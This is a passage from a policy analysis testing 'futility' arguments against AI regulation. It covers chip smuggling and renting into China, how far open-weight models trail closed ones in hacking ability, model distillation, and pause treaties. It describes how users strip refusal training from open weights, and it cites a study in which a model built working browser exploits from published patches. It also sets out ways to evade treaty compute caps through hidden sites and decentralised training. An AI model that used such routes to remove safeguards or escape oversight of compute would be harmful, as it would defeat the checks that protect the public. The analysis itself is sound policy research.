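| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
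| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and renting account for most of the uncertainty. The range for each is more than twice as wide as the range for Chinese chips and six or seven times as wide as the range for legal purchases. Smuggled and rented compute together make up about half of the total. Grunewald later estimated their share at almost half, and Wang put rented compute alone at about 30%.

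ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from demand, meaning the compute needed to train Chinese models and answer users' requests, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate depends on how much of their capacity companies are assumed to use. The work itself required only about 558,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's total assumes that companies use 20% of their capacity on average, and at 40% it would be 1.4 million.

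For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so Chinese companies had access to around 14% of them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027 if present leaks continue, and 12 times as much if it stops smuggling, restricts renting and withdraws the H200 licences. On these figures, the workarounds and licensed sales together double the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have.

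That is a large leak, but testing the futility forecast requires comparing what Chinese companies had with what they would have had without controls. The best evidence is the reported orders for two million H200s, since an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If all the orders were genuine and came on top of the existing 2.8 million, buyers were about 40% short of what they wanted. If half were genuine, they were about 25% short.

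Both percentages are rough. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, and companies that could import freely would smuggle and rent less. But without controls, they would have spent years buying better chips than the H200. Beijing's restrictions complicate the calculation further, because the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were part of a shortage that the American government was no longer causing.

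### What the companies say

Chinese executives have described the shortage. On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres.

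Both men had something to gain from saying so. Blaming Washington in advance makes a late product easier to explain, and complaints may encourage officials to grant licences. But admitting a shortage can also frighten investors, and an executive who believed that Huawei's chips or smuggled ones could fill the gap would have had good reason to mention it. The statements are better evidence of what the companies expect than of delays that have already happened.

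Lenders and chip buyers provide similar evidence. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. A wait that long is direct evidence against foreign availability in sufficient quantity, although it also shows that Chinese makers have no trouble finding customers.

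Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls will only speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. In April 2026, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), he compared the policy with the decline of American telecommunications companies, which he said government policy had driven out of most of the world. Nvidia earns money from the chips it sells to China, so it would benefit from looser controls whether or not Huang is right. Futurum argues that he would also lose more than anyone if China built a strong chip industry, which gives him a reason to take that danger seriously.

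Supporters of the controls have interests too. Rhodium names Anthropic among those calling for stricter rules, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Nvidia's two claims are in tension. If smuggling is negligible, the controls have kept most restricted chips out of China, and anyone who calls them futile has to show that something else filled the gap. Huang points to Chinese industry, but Huawei, its largest chipmaker, was still producing less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

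### Did the controls build up Chinese industry?

Huang's claim about self-reliance is that the controls backfire (perversity), not that they have no effect (futility), so it could be true even if they have caused a shortage. It is true if China's chip industry is larger than it would have been without the controls.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* presents the case as a correlation between stricter American controls and faster Chinese chip development. But demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in the same years, and Beijing's plans for self-sufficiency date back to 2006. The causation may also run the other way, since American officials tend to tighten controls when they see China advancing.

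Nvidia's falling market share is no better as evidence. Suppose Chinese makers sell 5 chips for every 95 that Nvidia sells, and a control then cuts Nvidia's sales to 6. Nvidia's share drops from 95% to about 55%, although Chinese makers have not produced any more chips. Huawei's output did grow, but Nvidia's share alone cannot show how much of that growth the controls caused.

A firm-level comparison would be more informative. Researchers could match Chinese companies that relied heavily on restricted chips with similar companies that did not, and see whether the first group switched to domestic suppliers or increased research spending more after each rule. This would remove the effect of rising demand, which both groups shared. It would still miss government subsidies that reached both groups, and money that moved into AI chips from other parts of the industry. The closest evidence so far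 is Gregory Allen's finding that China's largest equipment makers did not increase research spending faster after the controls. That counts against the perversity claim, but it concerns chipmaking equipment rather than chips.

If export controls were driving China's search for substitutes, the relaxations of 2025 should have weakened it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that permission to sell H200s did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI hardware, and Beijing even kept the chips out. This is strong evidence against the idea that selling chips now will keep China dependent, because that strategy needs Beijing's cooperation.

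It is weaker evidence against the perversity claim itself, because the observed behaviour fits two explanations. Chinese officials may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, in which case the controls made little difference. Or the controls may have convinced them that American supplies could stop at any time, and a relaxation that Washington could reverse within months would hardly have reassured them.

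US controls on chips and on what is needed to make them also have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. Restricting Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while restricting lithography machines and HBM limits what Huawei can sell them. CFR attributes SMIC's inability to move beyond 7 nanometres to the equipment controls. Someone could therefore accept that the chip controls helped Huawei and still expect the two policies together to hold it back.

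Rhodium's scenarios show how large the perverse effect would have to be. They give the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers.

| Policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is completely right, and strict enforcement is the only thing that turns weak growth into strong growth, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under looser controls with weak growth. Even in this extreme version of the perversity claim, the United States would have a larger lead for several years before the benefit of the controls disappeared by 2030. The ratio could then move in China's favour, since China would have the stronger industry. These projections rest on assumptions about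 factories that do not yet exist, and they depend heavily on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make HBM.

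## Open weights and copied models, 2023 to 2026

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful AI model, but they do much less to stop people from running a model that someone else has trained and published. Meta helped to popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023, and by 2026 Chinese developers were publishing the most capable open-weight models. Opponents of AI rules have predicted that rules for American developers will be pointless because people can download comparable models from abroad. They have also predicted that requiring safeguards in a model will be pointless because users can remove them.

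### Free copies, scarce chips

Published weights, like the encryption software of the 1990s, cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the options a developer permanently loses by releasing weights, including monitoring users, banning them and withdrawing the model.

Unlike Zimmermann's PGP, a large model needs expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and serving millions of people takes far more. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights partly gets around that shortage, since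 hosting companies elsewhere can then run K3 on their own chips, but it does not give Moonshot the chips to train a successor.

The shortage is a much smaller obstacle to a criminal who needs only one copy. AISI estimated that a long simulated hacking attempt costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the best models within a year.

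### Who made the forecasts

Both arguments came up in the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

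Dally had given the Senate a version of the first forecast in 2023, when he said that rules would not work unless every major power took part. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a related argument in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Closing American models to keep them from China, he wrote, "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He expected adversaries to steal closed models anyway. Newsom made a third kind of futility argument in his veto message, about the bill's threshold. He warned that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

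The second forecast came mainly from researchers who wanted rules to target something other than the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model does not have, so defences against misuse should mostly lie outside it. Jeremy Howard, founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that developers who publish weights cannot control what others do with them, and that lawmakers should regulate the deployment of AI systems rather than the release of models. None of the three argues in these pieces that all regulation is futile. Wiener met part of the objection by amending SB 1047 so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled.

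On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone until the government reversed the order. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this "the market's reply" and argue that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying its models to foreigners, who will turn to open ones.

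Yet they reject the same argument when people use it against rules at home. They point out that China has for years required a security assessment before the public release of AI services, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. American developers who accepted a review before release would therefore not be taking on a restriction that their Chinese competitors avoid. But the Chinese reviews have not stopped companies from publishing models that help with hacking. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

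A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review that lets the government test the hacking abilities of leading models up to 30 days before release. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models would be exempt. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had finalised the review's framework but not published it.

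The exemption looks backwards, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot withdraw an open one. The exemption would make more sense if every open model could do only what officials had already seen a closed model do months earlier.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

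Open models also come from outside the United States and China. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web, although K3.1 Pro was the leading open model in Raschka's comparison.

An open model's measured lag is shortest on the day of its release. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out. Estimates of the lag also depend on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are better evidence because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

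For rules about dangerous capabilities, the lag in those capabilities matters more than the lag in general capabilities. Three groups have measured it for hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several benchmarks. Epoch AI built a hacking version of its capabilities index, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*.

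| Source | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
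| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo | General | 175 days |

AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. But it warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

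A lag in months can understate the difference between models, as Kimi K3's results show. Raschka estimated that K3 was 95 days behind in general ability. In the joint government tests, however, the best American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI / CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it access to the network.

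Predictions in 2024 that strong open models would soon come from outside the United States were correct. When California's legislature voted that August, the best-known open model was Meta's, so a rule that stopped Meta from publishing would have removed the product that many people abroad were downloading. Within six months, DeepSeek had released R1.

The forecast is less accurate about the quality of the substitutes. GLM-5.2 could replace the withdrawn Anthropic models for much ordinary work, but the Commerce Department issued the order because of hacking. On CAISI's exploit-writing benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview, which was already two months old. Foreign hackers who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could not download a model as good at hacking.

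The evidence that customers are using the substitutes is also better than it was in the encryption debate, when critics mostly counted products. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. People who use such a service are unusually willing to switch models, so the share elsewhere is probably much lower.

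### Can a safeguard survive?

Most safeguards come from training a finished model to refuse certain requests. AISI writes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, and CAISI says that users who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. For this kind of safeguard, the second forecast is right. Some models barely need modifying. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

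Some researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer by simulating attempts to undo them during training and adjusting the model until those attempts fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that safeguards built this way held through hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test conditions defeated the protection, and warned that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

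A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A first filter flagged documents that contained terms linked to biological threats, and in some versions a second program decided which flagged documents to remove. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

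This is strong evidence against the claim that users can remove any safeguard with little effort. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering hinders an attacker with a good collection of documents less than one who relies on what the model learned in training. The models were also several hundred times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Hacking skills are harder to filter out because many of them are also needed for ordinary programming, which developers want their models to be good at.

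Regulators can also assume that users will remove a model's safeguards, and require developers to test what it can do without them. OpenAI ran such tests voluntarily before it published its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version for misuse in biology and hacking and reported that it still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. They also found that it might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with existing open models.

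That second comparison is effectively a foreign availability test. It can justify a release that adds little to what is already available. But if every developer uses it, each release raises the baseline for the next, and many small additions can lead to a model that nobody would have approved in a single step.

Developers outside a rule's jurisdiction do not have to adopt any of these measures. Z.ai and Moonshot would not have to filter their training data even if Washington or Sacramento required it, so the value of even a durable safeguard depends on how long a foreign model without it takes to reach the same capability.

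### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can train its own model on a closed model's answers without getting the weights, a method called distillation. The new model gains skill mainly in the areas the competitor's questions cover. Distillation takes more time and compute than copying a file, and the closed model's owner can make it harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

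On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason for the shrinking gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several reasons.

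Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3 and credits original changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, repeats the denial and offers K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the American accusation, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Neither point is strong evidence against distillation, because a developer can design a new architecture and then train it on another company's answers, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so much of what it learned may predate the stronger defences.

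The evidence that the new defences worked is no stronger. From late July to late October, Chinese companies released no flagship models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. According to 佘, some people took this as a sign that the defences had cut off the Chinese companies' main source of progress. But three months is a short time between flagships, and a chip shortage could have had the same effect.

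A better clue is that K3 is much weaker at hacking than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. American companies try to block dangerous hacking help, so a competitor learning from their models' answers would find few of that kind. Still, K3's developers may just have put less effort into hacking. A more direct test would compare how much a developer's models improved in the same subjects before and after it lost access to American models' answers, but nobody outside the companies has the data to do that.

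### What a few months are worth

If a rule binds only the most capable closed models and an open model reaches the same level five months later, the rule cannot permanently deny anyone the capability, but it can give defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

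The length of that period depends partly on the rule, though some forecasts treat the lag as fixed. If a review holds back a closed model for 30 days and the open competitor arrives on the same date as before, the public lag shrinks from about 150 days to 120. Defenders who get access during the review still have the full 150 days. If the competitor relies on distilling the closed model, the review may also delay the competitor by up to 30 days, because its developer cannot collect the closed model's answers until the model is released.

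A five-month delay could be valuable against hacking, because it gives defenders a long time to repair a program, but nearly worthless against a biological weapon, because it is a very short time to develop a vaccine. Defenders also differ in how quickly they can respond. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

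Supporters of restrictions also made forecasts. In April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos by early autumn, although it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165. Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open in April.

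"Black October" followed, a rush of reports of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. The reports are ambiguous evidence because they result from defenders finding and disclosing flaws as well as from attackers.

Even if GLM-5.3 did little harm, an open Mythos in April might still have been harmful, because defenders had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 came out. Little harm that autumn could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay prevented harm, and these explanations have opposite implications for regulation. Researchers could begin to separate them by counting how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit were repaired between April and GLM-5.3's release.

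Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A head start of several months does not help someone whose browser has not been updated. The remedy is for software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

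## Proposals to pause AI development, 2023 to 2026

Rules for open-weight models can at best delay a dangerous capability by some months. Supporters of a *pause* want to stop developers everywhere from reaching such a capability, through an agreed or imposed halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or compute. Opponents reply that development would continue abroad, in hidden data centres, on scattered small machines or through better methods. They also predict that rival governments would never agree to a pause. That is a separate forecast and needs different evidence.

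### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. As the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains, the letter did not ask anyone to stop other AI research or withdraw existing products. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

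The institute's second appeal, in October 2025, had no fixed end date. It called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human minds, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement contains no threshold and no method of checking compliance, so it gives little basis for predicting how developers would get around a ban.

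The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, has published a much more detailed design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

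- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models during the halt, which might last for decades. The cap is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

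Proposals multiplied in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, according to 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban because it would also give up the medical benefits of AI.

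Amodei (2026) made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked developers to slow down enough to make each model safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that this would not mean halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then, but by 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

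### Development abroad

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most influential version of the first forecast on 8 September 2026. He said the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its lead (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

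Supporters of a treaty largely accept this forecast for a pause by only one country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. Catching up here means reaching the level at which the leaders stopped, and reaching superintelligence might take much longer.

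A six-month pause would last about as long as the average lag between Chinese and American models, which Epoch AI measured at seven months. The pause might lengthen that lag, because Chinese developers would have no new American models or papers to learn from. It might also shorten the lag if American researchers moved to countries that had not paused.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres. A country that wanted to take over the work would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a few factories make nearly all such chips. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the coalition restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan control most of that supply, so the restrictions could plausibly stop countries without a chip industry. They would work poorly against China, which already has hundreds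 of thousands of Huawei's chips. A pause has to include China, and the possibility that China would refuse to join is a separate objection from the claim that a pause would be evaded.

### Hidden data centres

A government could also sign a treaty and train AI models in secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, describes how states might stockpile chips before a ban begins or keep inspectors out of military data centres. Rivals who suspected secret training could not rule it out, even if the government had complied.

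The usual reply is that the largest data centres are impossible to hide. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that inspectors can find them from satellite images and their demand on the power grid. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis was built for 350 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares the planned expansions of such sites with the biggest aluminium smelters.

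That is true of sites as large as Colossus, but a low cap makes much smaller sites important. An H100 running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed performs about 2.5 × 10^22 operations a year, so about 4,000 of them could complete 10^26 in a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. With cooling, they would need roughly 6 megawatts, less than 2% of the power for Colossus. A government could fit them on an existing military base.

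Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that 4,000 chips were missing. New chips are fairly easy to count because few factories make them, but chips already sold are harder to trace. Smugglers alone had probably brought several hundred thousand H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for many such sites.

However, smuggling may be a smaller problem under a treaty than these figures suggest. China has little reason to help the United States find chips smuggled past export controls, but if it had signed a treaty, its own police could look for them and Chinese companies would have to explain where they got their chips. The United States would still need to trust the result. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under them although neither trusted the other.

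A secret project also needs people with the skills to contribute to frontier research, and Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. If dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, foreign intelligence services would probably notice.

### Training over many small sites

A developer who cannot hide one large site might use many small ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Some engineers see this difficulty as a benefit. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its method as a direct attack on the compute bottleneck that regulators rely on.

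In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo avoids most of the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then sends the total change, and the sites average their changes. Engineers can also compress the data sent between sites by a factor of 100 or more.

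The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted. Training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI suggests, by extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Developers have already trained sizeable models this way. The largest runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) described a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Each participant supplied eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the participants were using small professional installations rather than home computers.

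Home computers can also train models together, on a smaller scale. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as one on H100s in a data centre. The model's size and its 500 billion training tokens imply that the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations.

| Training run or legal threshold | Operations |
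|---|---|
| MIRI treaty: monitoring begins | 10^22 |
| *Agora* run, mostly on consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| *Covenant-72B* | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| MIRI treaty: training forbidden | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act: extra duties begin | 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| California's SB 53: duties begin | 10^26 |

Epoch AI expected decentralised projects to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. The projects' largest training runs had grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the biggest companies, but had started about a thousand times smaller. Such projects also need to find enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cautions that AI training differs greatly from this work, so the figure shows only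 roughly how much compute volunteers might pool. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's, with about $30 billion of equipment, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations.

This forecast is reassuring only while the big companies keep training more capable models. Under a pause they would stop, and what would matter is how close other training runs were to the compute limit. The run described in *Covenant-72B* had already used almost half of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Still, a run that just exceeded the limit would produce a model much weaker than those people were already using in 2026, so it would break the treaty without defeating its purpose.

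Rahman simulated a rich developer who tries to do this deliberately, using sites small enough to escape registration under MIRI's treaty and training for up to two years. He estimated that the hardware would cost under $2 million for a run above 10^24 operations, $31 million for one above 10^25 and $3.8 billion for one above 10^26. A government could afford any of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a state could also easily afford a run split between 20 data centres, even if it cost 30% more.

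Rahman concludes that such a developer could match current frontier models, but his own figures suggest a weaker model. He estimates that a single data centre could match the model from the 10^26 run with about 2 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of GPT-5's total. That estimate is uncertain because he based the efficiency losses on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while his largest runs have thousands. Rahman works for MIRI, which wants the treaty, so his evidence that developers could break the original version deserves more weight than the same claim from an opponent.

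Small sites would be hard to detect because they give off too little heat and use too little power to stand out, and Rahman thinks that watching internet traffic would not work either. He recommends registering chips by their memory as well as their speed, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. A secret project with thousands of sites would need many people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. The volunteer projects advertise for contributors and let strangers join, so an inspector could join too.

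### A cap that loosens by itself

Efficiency gains are a greater threat to a compute cap, because developers can exploit them without breaking any rule. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly improvement, which is close to halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2^6, or 64, in four years. Developers could then train a model within a limit of 10^24 operations that would have needed 6.4 × 10^25 at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 1.6 × 10^22.

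| Years after the cap begins | What 10^24 operations are worth in starting-year compute | Cap that holds capability constant | Matching limit on unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.25 |

The last column poses the biggest problem for a treaty. Inspectors can plausibly keep track of groups of 16 data-centre chips, but a quarter of an H100 is about as powerful as an expensive gaming card, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor consumer computers. The *Agora* volunteers had already exceeded the fourth-year cap by July 2026.

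Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the top of that range, the cap would have to fall to one-sixtieth of its initial level in the first year to keep up. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

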